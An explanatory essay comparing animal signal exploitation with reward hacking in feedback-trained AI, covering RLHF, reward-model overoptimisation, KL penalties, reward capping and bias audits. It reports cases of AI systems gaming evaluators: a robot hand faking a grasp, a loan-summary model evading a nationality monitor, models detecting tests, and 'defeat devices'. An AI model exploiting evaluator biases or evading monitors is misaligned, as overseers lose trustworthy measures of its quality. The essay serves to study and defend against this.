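# How Human and Model Evaluators Can Resist Agents That Exploit Their Biases

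## How animal signalling compares with training on feedback

Developers train many AI systems (agents) on the judgement of an evaluator, a person or model whose approval determines the agent's reward. The evaluator is meant to measure true quality, such as whether an answer is correct. Evaluators also have biases, so some features, such as length or a confident tone, raise their approval without raising quality. Exploitation occurs when training raises approval through these features. Animals face a similar problem. A female choosing a mate, or a bird feeding a chick, acts on signals from another animal whose interests may differ from her own. Biologists have argued since the 1970s about when such signals mislead and when they stay reliable.

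In an early example from AI, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots by showing people pairs of short video clips and asking which was better. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to hold its hand in front of the object instead, which looked like a grasp from the camera's angle. The evaluators had trouble judging depth in the video, and the team fixed this case by adding thick white lines to the scene as a visual cue. The robot didn't need any notion of a camera or a viewer to learn this behavior, because some movements looked like a grasp, people preferred those clips, and training made those movements more common.

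### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The robots learned by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) scaled up to video games and simulated robots. The system runs three processes at once. A person watches pairs of clips of the agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better clip in each pair. A separate network, the reward model, learns to predict those choices. A standard learning algorithm adjusts the agent to earn more of the reward that the model predicts. Because the reward model scores everything the agent does, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions. Teaching a robot to do a backflip took about 900 comparisons and under an hour of a person's time, while the agent built up about 70 hours of simulated experience.

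The reward model turns choices into scores with a simple formula. If R(A) and R(B) are the total rewards it assigns to clips A and B, then

P(person prefers A) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B)).

If two clips have equal rewards, the model predicts that people will choose each one half the time. If clip A's reward is one point higher, it predicts that people will choose A about 73% of the time, and if it is two points higher, about 88%. Training adjusts the rewards until these predictions fit the recorded choices. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because raters make some mistakes even when one clip is far better. With this assumption, the predicted preference never rises above 95%.

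Language models are trained in much the same way, with pairs of written answers instead of clips. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard version, in which the agent maximises the reward model's score minus a penalty that grows as its outputs drift from those of a reference model. The penalty applies equally whether the drift improves the answers or flatters the evaluator.

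Developers often replace the human raters with a model judge, a language model that grades another model's output. This is cheaper, but the agent then trains on one model's approximation of what people value, and Wang and colleagues warn that it can learn to exploit the judge's blind spots. Automatic checkers, such as unit tests for code, are less susceptible to flattery, but they measure less. A checker that checks only the final answer rewards a lucky guess with invented reasoning as much as a valid derivation.

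### Signals, traps and honesty in animals

Biologists commonly define a signal as an act or structure that affects the behaviour of other organisms, evolved because of those effects, and works because the response also evolved (*The Transition from Animal to Linguistic Communication*). A vervet monkey's "cough" call at the sight of an eagle is a signal, and the receivers are the monkeys that hear it and run for dense bushes. A mouse rustling in the grass may attract an owl, but the rustle is not a signal because it did not evolve to attract owls.

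In sensory exploitation, signals evolve to trigger a response the receiver already had, which may have evolved for another purpose. Males of the water mite *Neumania papillator* tremble their legs near a hunting female, who reacts as she would to prey, and this gives the male a chance to mate. In a sensory trap, the signal imitates something specific that the receiver has reason to respond to. The two terms overlap a good deal, and the mite's trembling fits both. Some male fiddler crabs build hoods of sand beside their burrows, and females approach them as they would any object that offers shelter. This trap doesn't harm the female crab, who finds a male sooner and is less likely to be eaten on the way.

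A supernormal stimulus is an exaggerated stimulus that draws a stronger response than the natural one. *Why Are No Animal Communication Systems Simple Languages?* (Beecher, 2021) gives the ornamental tail of the male long-tailed widowbird as an example. Brood parasitism clearly harms the receiver, because a cuckoo lays its egg in another bird's nest and the host spends the season raising a chick that is not its own.

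An honest signal gives the receiver information about something it cannot observe directly, and is reliable enough for the receiver to choose a suitable response. *Honest Signaling* (Hurd, 2010) uses the standard example of a toad's croak. Large toads croak at a lower pitch because of the physics of sound production, so pitch carries information about size. Hurd calls a signal deceptive if it draws a response that benefits the signaller but would have suited the receiver only if the facts had been different.

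An honest-signalling equilibrium is a stable state in which signals are informative and neither side gains by changing its strategy. Signalling can be honest in this sense even when a fair number of signals are false. In some flocks of birds, about half of a sentry's alarm calls come when there is no predator, and the sentry takes the food that the others leave behind. Hurd argues that if the flock's responses already reflect these odds, the birds are taking a known risk and have not been deceived. The same reasoning applies to an evaluator with a known error rate, but training can change that rate. A developer who measures it before training has measured it on outputs that the agent had not yet adapted to the evaluator.

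### Manipulation and sales resistance

In 1978, Richard Dawkins and John Krebs argued that because selection acts on individuals, it favours signallers that get others to act in the signaller's interest, "whether or not this is to the advantage of the manipulated individuals" (quoted in Beecher). They were attacking the prevailing view among early students of animal behaviour, that animals signal to share information for the good of the species. Amotz Zahavi held nearly the opposite view to theirs, that signals must be honest. *The Handicap Principle* recounts how later theorists tried to resolve the disagreement.

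Threat displays were a natural test of whether signals carry information about intentions. If two animals are contesting a territory and one honestly shows how far it will go, its rival need only go slightly further to win. One would therefore expect displays to reveal nothing about intentions. Peter Caryl reviewed the evidence on birds in 1979 and found that few if any threat displays led to an attack more than half the time. Reviews in the early 2000s found that the displays do predict attack, though weakly. Hurd concludes that they are informative but quite ambiguous, which doesn't fully support either side.

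As Beecher points out, the 1978 argument gave the receiver no active role. If responding to signals can reduce a receiver's fitness, selection will favour receivers that respond less, or only to signals that benefit them. In 1984, Krebs and Dawkins addressed this by describing two roles, a "manipulator" that alters the behaviour of others to its own advantage and a "mind-reader" that anticipates what others will do. *Ritual/Speech Coevolution* summarises their paper as saying that where interests conflict, signallers will try to exploit and deceive, and receivers will develop "sales resistance".

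They also predicted what the signals would look like. As Noble summarises it in *Cooperation, Conflict and the Evolution of Communication*, conflict leads to an arms race with ever more costly signals, while shared interests lead to cheap "conspiratorial whispers". The pattern has exceptions. A poisonous animal and a predator both gain if the predator stays away, yet warning colours are conspicuous. Aggressive animals often use cheap signals even though their interests seem opposed, perhaps because both would rather avoid a fight that could injure them. An evaluator's designer should therefore be slow to judge whether an agent is exploiting the evaluator by how elaborate or plain its output looks.

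Beecher cites a later suggestion that the arms race between manipulation and resistance could end in honest signals. Biologists still dispute the conditions for that, and Penn and Számadó (2021), in a commentary on the article, call Beecher's summary of honest-signalling theory inaccurate. A simpler point from the debate of 1978 and 1984, which both sides can accept, is that what happens to a bias depends on the receiver as well as the signaller, and above all on whether the receiver changes when it is fooled.

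### Matching the terms, and splitting the score

The parts of an animal signalling system line up with the parts of a training run as follows.

| Animal signalling | Training on feedback |
|---|---|
| Signaller | Agent |
| Receiver | Evaluator |
| Signal | Output that the evaluator sees |
| Fitness | Reward |
| Mutation | Sampling of varied outputs |
| Natural selection | Updates that make high-scoring outputs more likely |
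| Receiver bias | Evaluator bias |

To say how much of an agent's success comes from exploitation, it helps to split the evaluator's score into parts:

score = true quality + bias + noise.

Noise is the part of an evaluator's error that averages out when the evaluator, or a panel of similar evaluators, judges the same output many times, and bias is the part that remains. The reward model of Christiano and colleagues allows for noise by assuming that 10% of answers are random. The robot hand's high ratings came from bias, because anyone watching through that camera would tend to make the same mistake. Hiring more raters would not have helped, but adding the white lines did, because they reduced the bias.

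Suppose an agent's average score rises from 6 to 8 during training, and an independent check shows that true quality rose from 5 to 5.5. Since the noise averages to zero, the average bias must have grown from 1 to 2.5. A quarter of the increase in score is therefore real improvement, and the other three quarters are exploitation. This split is true by definition, but it can't be worked out from the scores alone, so it is useful in practice only to someone who can measure quality another way, at least on a sample.

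Wang and colleagues use the term "proxy gap" for the true reward minus the score the agent trains on. This equals the sum of bias and noise with the sign reversed. They reserve the term "reward hacking" for cases where the score rises while true quality falls. The agent in the example would not meet that definition because its answers improved, even though most of its score gain came from bias.

Random noise in human feedback can also become a bias in the reward model. The model learns from a limited set of human choices, so if a few careless ones happen to favour long replies, it may learn the same preference. If it does, then once its developers stop updating its weights, it gives every long reply the same undeserved bonus, and the agent can learn to write longer replies to get a higher score.

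### Where the comparison fails

The largest difference is in what happens to the receiver after a mistake. A small bird that raises a cuckoo chick usually loses its own brood. Birds that throw out the strange egg leave more young, so later generations become harder to fool without anyone intervening. When a reward model gives a bad answer a high score, its weights don't change, and it will make the same mistake on the next bad answer of that kind. Human raters do learn, but only if someone shows them the error. An evaluator therefore becomes harder to exploit only when people notice the problem and retrain the evaluator, replace it or improve its view, as OpenAI's team did by adding white lines to help raters judge depth.

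Christiano and colleagues trained some reward models only on comparisons gathered at the start of training. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which produced extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of moves. The reward model had captured only part of the goal, and there were no new comparisons to correct it.

Training is also directed, whereas mutations arise regardless of what would help the animal. A gradient-based algorithm samples some outputs, scores them, and shifts all of the agent's parameters to make the better-scoring outputs more likely. Sampling does resemble mutation in that an exploit has to turn up in a sample before such training can reinforce it. But an update that strengthens a habit in one answer can also strengthen it across many other prompts, and training can be fast. The Atari agents of 2017 finished training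 in about a day. Evolutionary timescales are therefore a poor guide to how long an evaluator's bias will go unexploited.

Finally, an agent may be able to reason about its evaluator. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, borrow a scale of deception from research on animals. A stick insect misleads predators by its shape. An opossum plays dead by instinct when it feels threatened. A poker player bluffs because of what she expects her opponent to believe. Most of the animal cases above need only the lower levels of this scale, though primates and some members of the crow family have shown more sophisticated social deception.

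It is often hard to tell which level an AI system has reached. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that summarised loan applications and earned reward for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any open mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language. It may have planned to get past the monitor, or it may just have picked up a habit. The difference matters to whoever redesigns the monitor, because a habit will probably stop working, at least until further training finds another, whereas an agent that can work out what the new monitor penalises could adjust at once.

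There is some evidence that models can recognise when they are being evaluated. *Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (Ferrara, 2026) cites tests from 2025 in which several leading models did this better than chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Animal receivers seldom have to deal with signallers that have this ability. The tests do not establish whether a given agent uses it to raise its score.

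### How AI researchers have used the biology

Recent work on AI deception borrows from signalling theory mainly to avoid arguments about intent. The survey *AI Deception* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2025) defines deception by its effects, citing Dawkins and Krebs among others. A signaller sends a signal, and the receiver forms a belief and acts on it. The signal is deceptive if the action is reasonable given the belief and actually or potentially benefits the signaller, and if the belief conflicts with the signaller's own. The receiver can be a person, another AI system or an evaluation system, so the definition can cover an agent that games its reward. To separate deception from ordinary error, the survey looks for false signals that become more likely as the benefit to the signaller grows, that recur in similar situations and that demonstrably change what the receiver does.

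The definition depends on mental states more than it first appears to, because its last condition requires the signaller to have a belief. It is hard to say what the robot hand believed about its grasp. Exploitation, in the sense of approval gained through bias, is easier to test for. The test requires a measure of true quality and a comparison of the agent before and after training, but no knowledge of the agent's beliefs.

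Ferrara argues that ordinary training can produce "defeat devices" in AI systems without anyone building them in, much as predators drive the evolution of camouflage in prey that don't know they are hiding. A defeat device, a term from car emissions law, is a mechanism that detects a test and changes behaviour to pass it. This kind of concealment keeps a flaw out of the evaluator's sight, so true quality falls but the score does not. Ferrara describes the analogy as structural only, does not claim that AI systems have fitness functions or a drive to survive, and reports no new experiments. The analogy is a good reason to test for concealment, but it doesn't show how often training produces it.

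## Why exaggerated signals win approval, and how to cap what they earn

A herring gull chick begs by pecking at the red patch on its parent's yellow bill. In the 1940s the Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen used cardboard models of gull heads to find out which features of the bill triggered the pecking, and this work made supernormal stimuli famous. Hailman's *Pecking of Laughing Gull Chicks* mentions Tinbergen and Perdeck's 1950 finding that a model with an extremely long, thin bill drew more pecks than a normal one. No gull has such a bill, so preferring it had never benefited the chicks or their ancestors. Similarly, an evaluator that has only seen ordinary answers can give its highest score to an answer unlike any of them, and training will push the agent towards that answer.

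### Tinbergen's red patch

In Tinbergen's original data, chicks pecked more at a black patch than at a red one, contrary to the best-known result from this work, that they prefer red. He later blamed this on having shown the red-patched model more often than the others, adjusted his figures, and described an experiment with equal showings that he had never carried out. Machteld (2013), a former doctoral student of the Leiden biologist Carel ten Cate, recalls that Tinbergen left his data sheets and models behind when he moved to Oxford, and that ten Cate found discrepancies between the sheets and the published figures.

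*Tinbergen revisited* (ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues, 2009) ran both versions of the experiment with replicas of the original models. When the researchers showed the red patch more often than the other colours, it again failed to come first, because the chicks lost interest in it disproportionately. When they showed all the models equally often, red came first and the others kept their order. Tinbergen's correction was about right, though he had no data for it at the time.

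Repetition can also distort measurements of human raters' biases. A rater who has just read forty answers full of bullet points may be tired of them, so a test that shows one style more often than the others can understate how much the rater likes it. Showing each style equally often, in random order, avoids this problem. Repetition doesn't affect a reward model with fixed weights, because it scores each answer separately.

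### Why the favourite can lie beyond anything rewarded

Staddon (1975), in *A Note on the Evolutionary Significance of "Supernormal" Stimuli*, gave an evolutionary explanation. Selection can correct an animal's responses only to stimuli the animal meets. Suppose a bird has to tell its eggs from pebbles, which are smaller. Birds that sit on pebbles waste their effort, so selection weakens the response to small objects. If no egg-like object larger than an egg ever turns up in the nest, a preference for such objects does the bird no harm, so selection doesn't weaken it.

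This explains why a preference for giant eggs could persist, but not why it would arise. Without selection on responses to oversized eggs, the response could as easily weaken as strengthen with size. Experiments on learning suggest one reason it might strengthen, which psychologists call peak shift. An animal that learns to respond to one stimulus and ignore a similar one often responds most strongly to a third, which differs from the ignored stimulus slightly more than the rewarded one does.

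A small calculation shows how it works. Let x be some feature of the stimulus, such as its size. The animal has earned a reward at x = 0 and nothing at x = −1. Each experience spreads to similar stimuli along a bell-shaped curve, and the unrewarded one counts half as much and against approval:

approval(x) = exp(−x²/2) − ½ exp(−(x + 1)²/2).

At the rewarded stimulus, x = 0, approval is about 0.70. The first curve peaks there, so it is flat, but the second curve, which is subtracted, is still falling as x increases. Moving to the right therefore raises approval. Setting the slope to zero gives x = ½(x + 1) exp(−x − ½), which holds at x ≈ 0.29. Approval there is about 0.74, higher than at the stimulus the animal was rewarded for.

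The size of the shift depends on how much the unrewarded stimulus counts and how far it lies from the rewarded one. If the two count equally, the peak moves to about 0.54. If the unrewarded stimulus again counts half as much but lies further away, at −2, the peak moves only to 0.11. In the original example, approval falls to 0.13 by x = 2, so the animal prefers a modest exaggeration and rejects an extreme one. This is consistent with *Peak shift discrimination learning as a mechanism of signal evolution* (Lynn, Cnaani and Papaj, 2005), which describes peak shift as a directional but limited preference.

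Ghirlanda and Enquist (2003), in *A century of generalization*, reviewed how animals respond to new stimuli and found much the same patterns in groups as different as insects and birds. The bell-shaped (Gaussian) curves used above fitted much of the data better than exponential ones. *A century of generalization* also reports no difference in principle between peak shift and supernormal stimulation, which suggests that one calculation can serve for both. But some response curves don't turn down again. Lindsay, Andersson and colleagues (2019), in *Endless forms of sexual selection*, call a preference "open-ended" if it shows no decline anywhere in the range studied. This matters to an evaluator because an agent trained against a curve with a nearby peak will stop there, while one trained against an open-ended curve will keep going.

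### Did the preference come before the signal?

If receivers can prefer signals beyond any they have met, some preferences should exist before any signaller exploits them. The textbook example comes from *Xiphophorus*, a genus of freshwater fish. Male swordtails have a long coloured extension of the lower tail fin, which males of their relatives, the platyfish, lack. In 1990 Alexandra Basolo reported that female platyfish preferred males of their own species to which she had attached artificial swords. Biologists then thought that platyfish had branched off before the sword evolved, so the females' preference seemed to be older than the sword.

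DNA evidence has since changed the family tree. In *Comprehensive phylogenetic analysis of all species of swordtails and platies*, Kang, Schartl and colleagues (2013) compared all 26 known species and concluded that the common ancestor of the genus most likely had a sword, which platyfish later lost. If so, female platyfish may have kept a preference that evolved together with the sword. In *Phylogenomic analyses of all species of swordtail fishes (genus Xiphophorus)*, Du, Ricci and colleagues (2024) used whole genomes and also found that the sword evolved before the platyfish did. They call this pattern "not compatible" with a pre-existing bias.

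That conclusion is too strong if it rests on platyfish alone, because the preference could still have evolved before the sword in an earlier ancestor. Kang and colleagues point to *Priapella*, a closely related genus whose males have no swords but whose females prefer males with them. But *Female discrimination against sworded males in a poeciliid fish* (Basolo, 2002) found the opposite in another swordless relative, *Heterandria bimaculata*, whose females preferred males without swords, regardless of sword length. It therefore remains unclear whether the sword or the preference came first in swordtails.

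The *Heterandria* result also bears on the gap in Staddon's argument, because receivers can have unchecked aversions as well as unchecked preferences, and there may be no general rule for which of the two a new feature will trigger. This matters less when the evaluator is used to train an agent. A reward model may score some strange answers far too low and others far too high, but training makes the high-scoring ones more common. The agent therefore learns to exploit the errors in its favour, even if the reward model's errors are evenly balanced overall.

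Fiddler crabs give a better idea of where a bias can come from. On a flat beach, anything above a crab's visual horizon may be a predator, and the crab's eyes are adapted to notice it. Courting males wave their one large claw above that line. Perez, Christy and Backwell (2016), in *Choosing a mate in a high predation environment*, filmed 28 females of the species *Uca terpsichores* as they chose between neighbouring males. The chosen males were no larger than the rejected ones, their waves had the same form, and they waved less while the female was approaching. The display seems to attract her attention and show her where the burrow is, and waving more than that doesn't improve the male's chances. All the males in the comparison were courting, so the study doesn't show how a male that never waved would have fared.

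Lindsay and colleagues suggest treating receiver bias as the null model for exaggerated signals, since bias alone can start and drive exaggeration. If training makes some feature of an agent's answers steadily more extreme, a developer could likewise treat evaluator bias as a sufficient explanation until someone shows that the feature also tracks quality.

### The cuckoo that sounds like a brood

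A common cuckoo chick pushes the host's eggs or young out of the nest and grows up alone, yet reed warblers feed it about as much as they would feed a whole brood of their own. To find out why, Davies, Kilner and Noble (1998) first replaced the cuckoo with a single blackbird or song thrush chick of similar size. The warblers brought less food, so size alone did not explain the feeding. They then played recordings of a cuckoo's begging calls beside the nest, and the feeding rate rose to the level for a cuckoo. The cuckoo's rapid call sounds much like several hungry warbler chicks calling at once.

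A second study, *Signals of need in parent-offspring communication and their exploitation* (Kilner, Noble and Davies, 1999), examined how the warblers decide how much food to bring. Parents combine the sight of open mouths with the sound of calling, which conveys need more accurately than either signal alone. A single cuckoo has only one mouth, so its visual display is weaker than a brood's, and it compensates with exaggerated calls. Kilner and colleagues conclude that the cuckoo succeeds by exploiting its hosts' predispositions, not by mimicking the brood's whole begging display. Evaluators that add up scores on several criteria can be exploited in the same way, because an agent can make up for missing evidence with extra fluency.

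These calls do not work on every bird. *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which great tits fed their young more often when they heard chicks of the shiny cowbird, a parasite that does not use great tits as hosts. Tian and colleagues expected the same of barn swallows, which cuckoos rarely use as hosts, but male swallows made fewer feeding visits when a speaker played cuckoo chick calls than when it was silent or played swallow chick calls. Females fed less in response to calls from cuckoos raised by warblers, but not clearly less in response to calls from a cuckoo raised by swallows.

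The experiment has weaknesses. The cuckoo recordings were three to six decibels quieter than the swallow recordings, and the calls of the swallow-raised cuckoo came from a single chick recorded on a phone. The swallow chicks' own calls had no consistent effect from year to year either, so the playback may not have worked as an ordinary begging signal. Even so, an exaggerated signal that works on one receiver can fail on another. An exploit that an agent learned against one reward model may likewise fail against another trained on different data.

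### From artificial females to reward models

Enquist and Arak (1993), in *Selection of exaggerated male traits by female aesthetic senses*, replaced the animal receiver with a small neural network. The input represented a male bird with a given tail length, and the strength of the output represented the female's response. A procedure that imitated natural selection trained the network to respond strongly to long tails and weakly to short ones (Down To Earth, *Turning on the sexually fastidious female*, 1993). The trained networks were biased towards certain forms of the signal, and Enquist and Arak argued that any mechanism for recognising signals will have such biases. These biases might be enough to explain elaborate ornaments.

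Critics replied in 1995 that networks with one-dimensional inputs and only a few units may not behave like real animals' recognition systems. They disputed that the networks' response to exaggerated signals closely resembled peak shift, and suspected that some related results were artefacts of how the networks were set up. The criticism has less force for reward models, which are themselves artificial networks. It still has some, because we can't tell from a network that responds to tail length how a far larger one will score unusual text.

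The way a reward model learns gives a more direct reason to expect the problem. The chosen and rejected answers in its training pairs correspond to the rewarded and unrewarded stimuli in the calculation. Suppose raters compared answers containing one citation with answers containing two, and chose two citations 73% of the time. By the formula for predicted preferences, the second citation is worth one point. A reward model that has learned to add a point per citation will score an answer with ten citations eight points above an answer with two, and predict that people would prefer it more than 99.9% of the time. Staddon's point applies almost unchanged, because raters saw no answers with more than two citations, so the training data contain nothing that could correct this extrapolation.

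Developers can look for this before training begins. Lindsay and colleagues recommend that biologists borrow a standard method from psychology and measure a receiver's response at many points along a signal. To test a reward model this way, developers can write versions of the same answer with zero, two, five, ten and thirty citations, without changing the substance, and plot the scores for citation counts well past the range in the training data. A curve that flattens or turns down is much less dangerous than one that keeps rising.

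### How quality falls as the score rises

Developers measure how far training has moved an agent with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting model. For each answer the trained agent gives, they divide its probability under the trained agent by its probability under the starting model and take the natural logarithm. The KL divergence is the average of these logarithms over the trained agent's answers, in units called nats. It is zero if the two models are identical. An agent that always gives one particular answer, which the starting model gave one time in 55, has moved 4 nats.

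Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used this measure to chart what happens when an agent optimises an imperfect reward model. Human judgements would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for the human and supplied the true scores. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, optimised agents against the smaller models, and watched both scores. The simplest method of optimisation was best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers, scores them all and keeps the highest. The true score, measured as a change from the starting model, followed the rule

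true score = d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence. The coefficient α gives the initial rate of improvement and β the rate at which over-optimisation eats into it. Best-of-n moves the agent by ln n − (n − 1)/n nats if no answers tie, so the rule can also give the true score for each number of samples. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, it works out as follows.

| d | KL divergence (nats) | Samples needed (n) | True score |
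|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | about 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4 | about 148 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 9 | about 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 16 | about 24 million | 0 |

Choosing the best of 22,000 answers gives no better quality than choosing the best of 6, and at d = 4 the improvement is gone entirely. The score on the smaller reward model keeps rising throughout. Best-of-n seldom goes that far in practice because the number of samples needed grows so fast, but reinforcement learning doesn't have that limit. Gao and colleagues fitted a slightly different rule for reinforcement learning, d(α − β ln d), which also rises and then falls.

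Larger reward models and more comparison data delayed the decline. The coefficients come from 2022 models and a stand-in for human judgement, so they are unsuitable for planning a training run today. But Rafailov and colleagues (2024) found similar declines with training methods that learn directly from preferences, without a separate reward model.

### KL penalties, early stopping and heavy tails

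If quality rises and then falls with distance, it makes sense to limit the distance. Developers can stop training early or use the KL penalty, the usual penalty for drift. In Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning runs, the penalty raised the agent's score on the small reward model at a given distance, but not its true score. It helped about as much as stopping early, although they cautioned that this might depend on their settings.

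Both methods work only if the developer knows roughly where quality peaks, which requires checking quality independently at intervals during training. Distance from the starting model is also a poor guide to harm. If the starting model opens one answer in ten by praising the user's question, an agent that learns to do so every time, and changes nothing else, moves only ln 10, or 2.3 nats. A penalty that allows useful improvement will usually allow this change too.

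Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, found a case in which the penalty fails altogether. It arises when errors in the reward have a heavy tail, meaning that the chance of an extreme error falls more slowly than any exponential. Suppose that under the starting model the chance of an answer earning more than t points through error is 1/t² for large t. Answers worth over a million undeserved points then turn up once in a trillion. Now let the agent give such answers once in a thousand times and otherwise behave as before. Its average reward rises by about 1,000 points or more. The KL divergence is roughly

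0.001 × ln(0.001 / 0.000000000001) ≈ 0.02 nats.

The gain in reward outweighs almost any penalty on so small a divergence. True quality has hardly changed, since 999 answers in a thousand are the same as before. If instead the chance of exceeding t points were exp(−t), the same manoeuvre would require a divergence of nearly 1,000 nats, about one nat for each point gained, and a reasonable penalty would prevent it. The manoeuvre works under heavy tails because extreme rewards grow much faster than the logarithm of their rarity.

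Kwa and colleagues prove that, in general, when reward is heavy-tailed, some agents earn an arbitrarily high average reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence, with no gain in quality. When the error is light-tailed and independent of quality, loosening the KL penalty does improve true quality. They also searched several open reward models for extreme scores and found results consistent with light tails. They prove that the bad agents exist, but not that training would find an answer that turns up once in a trillion samples. Heavy tails are therefore a weak reason to distrust KL penalties with ordinary reward models, and a stronger one when the reward is something like sales or views, where a few enormous values can dominate the average.

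### Making each further exaggeration count for less

Male túngara frogs in Central America call with a whine and can add short "chucks". Females prefer calls with more chucks, and so do the bats that hunt the frogs by ear. *Signal Perception in Frogs and Bats and the Evolution of Mating Signals* (Akre et al., 2011) found that both compare the number of chucks by ratio. Going from one chuck to two doubles the number, which is easy to notice, but going from five to six adds only 20%, which is much harder to notice. Each extra chuck therefore adds less to a male's appeal than the one before. It also adds less to his danger from bats, so the paper argues that the females' own perception can limit how elaborate the call becomes.

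The equivalent for a reward is to take its logarithm, so that every doubling earns the same amount. This slows the agent down and can also make a KL penalty work again. If the chance of exceeding t points is 1/t², the chance that the logarithm exceeds s is exp(−2s), which is no longer a heavy tail. But proportional perception has no ceiling, so an agent that can easily keep doubling a feature will keep earning more. The experiments also don't show that the frogs' perception evolved as a defence, since many animals judge sounds and quantities by ratio when nobody is trying to exploit them.

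*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu et al., 2025) recommends a bounded reward that rises quickly at first and then levels off. The method subtracts the score of a reference answer to the same prompt and passes the difference z through the function 1/(1 + exp(−z)). Reward models use the same function to predict choices, so the result is the predicted probability that a person would prefer the new answer to the reference. An answer two points better than the reference gets a reward of 0.88, and one ten points better gets almost exactly 1. The last eight points therefore add about a third as much reward as the first two, instead of four times as much.

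A ceiling on the reward also lets the KL penalty limit how far the agent moves from the starting model. If the reward lies between 0 and 1 and the penalty is λ per nat, moving more than 1/λ nats adds more penalty than the agent can gain in reward. With λ = 0.1, the limit is 10 nats, however heavy the tail of the original score. Quality peaked at 4 nats in the table, far below this limit, so training still requires quality checks.

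Fu and colleagues tested their method on models with 2 billion and 8 billion parameters. Its win rate on the benchmark AlpacaEval 2.0 was at least five percentage points higher than those of the alternatives, and it remained effective over two full passes through the training data, while other methods deteriorated. This is good evidence that levelling off helps, but the models were small, and AlpacaEval relies on a model judge, which may share some of the reward model's biases.

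*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) uses the logarithm of the same function and adds the results for helpfulness and harmlessness. This guards against an answer making up for a shortfall on one criterion with a surplus on the other, as the cuckoo makes up for a weak display with a loud one. Suppose an answer is three points worse than the reference on one criterion and five points better on the other. On raw scores it wins by two points. After the transformation it gets about −3.1, while an answer that matches the reference on both gets −1.4 and wins.

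### What a cap cannot fix

A cap changes how much an answer earns but not its rank, so best-of-n sampling picks the same answer with or without it. The cap helps only in training, where the size of the reward affects how much the agent's behaviour changes. Some training algorithms partly undo this benefit. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), for instance, compares several answers to the same prompt and, in its standard form, divides the differences in reward by the rewards' standard deviation. If all the answers score near the ceiling, at 0.990 and 0.995, say, this division makes the small gaps between them large again. A developer who caps rewards should check what the algorithm does to them afterwards.

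The cap also leaves bias within the ordinary range in place. In the citation example, going from two citations to four still raises the reward from 0.50 to 0.88, whether or not the extra citations support anything. A lower cap would reduce that gain, but also the gain from real improvements, because the cap acts on the total score and can't separate quality from bias. An agent whose answers already score well above the reference has little reason to improve them.

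A cap also doesn't help when a wrong answer looks just like a right one. If the evaluator can't tell a sound proof from one with a hidden gap, both earn the same reward without any exaggeration. Limiting the reward then matters much less than how often the agent produces the flaw and how often the evaluator misses it.

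## Predicting which biases training will exploit

A developer can measure both rates before training begins. In this audit, the developer measures how the evaluator responds to each suspect feature, samples the untrained agent to see how often it produces that feature, multiplies the two rates, and ranks the results. Developers often stop after the first step and so learn only about the evaluator.

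### Measuring the evaluator's biases with matched pairs

Ordinary pairs of answers make a bias hard to isolate because they differ in several ways at once. A longer answer, for example, often contains more information too. A matched pair keeps the content the same and changes one feature. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) built such pairs for five features common in machine-written text: length, list formatting, jargon, excessive agreement with the user, and vagueness. A language model rewrote an answer to exaggerate one feature, then rewrote the result to remove that feature. The team compared the two rewritten versions with each other, rather than the exaggerated version with the original, because rewriting can leave traces of its own that an evaluator might respond to.

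For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs. The team then compared the majority's choices with those of reward models and model judges. Averaged over the five features, the models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations. On jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with it more than 50% of the time, which is worse than chance.

Comparing models' preferences with people's is essential for identifying the worst biases. The models preferred the version with a list in 89.5% of pairs, the highest rate among the five biases, so a developer who looked only at the models' preferences would have tried to fix lists first. But people usually preferred the list too, and the reward models disagreed with them on only about 15% of pairs. By contrast, model judges preferred the overly agreeable answer about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the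 time.

This method uses the human majority as a stand-in for true quality, so it misses any bias that people share with the model. Where answers are checkable, a developer can measure the false-positive rate directly by giving the evaluator wrong answers that show the feature and counting how many it accepts. The method also misses any bias towards certain kinds of question, because it compares matched answers to a single question.

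Bharadwaj and colleagues traced some of the biases to the reward models' training data. When only one of two answers used a list, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time. In the matched pairs, the five features had an average correlation of +0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's. Training may therefore have turned slight imbalances in the data into strong preferences in the model. They retrained the reward models on extra pairs that marked the exaggerated version as worse, but average disagreement fell only to 32.5%.

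Asking a judge the same question repeatedly doesn't reveal its biases. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 model judges and measured position bias, which is how far the win rate of answers in one position departs from 0.5. It ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, for which one position won about 69% of the time. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave almost the same verdicts every time they judged the same pairs, yet both had a position bias above 0.10. Averaging their repeated verdicts would therefore not remove the bias. The large difference between the two Gemini models suggests that developers should audit each judge separately, even within one family.

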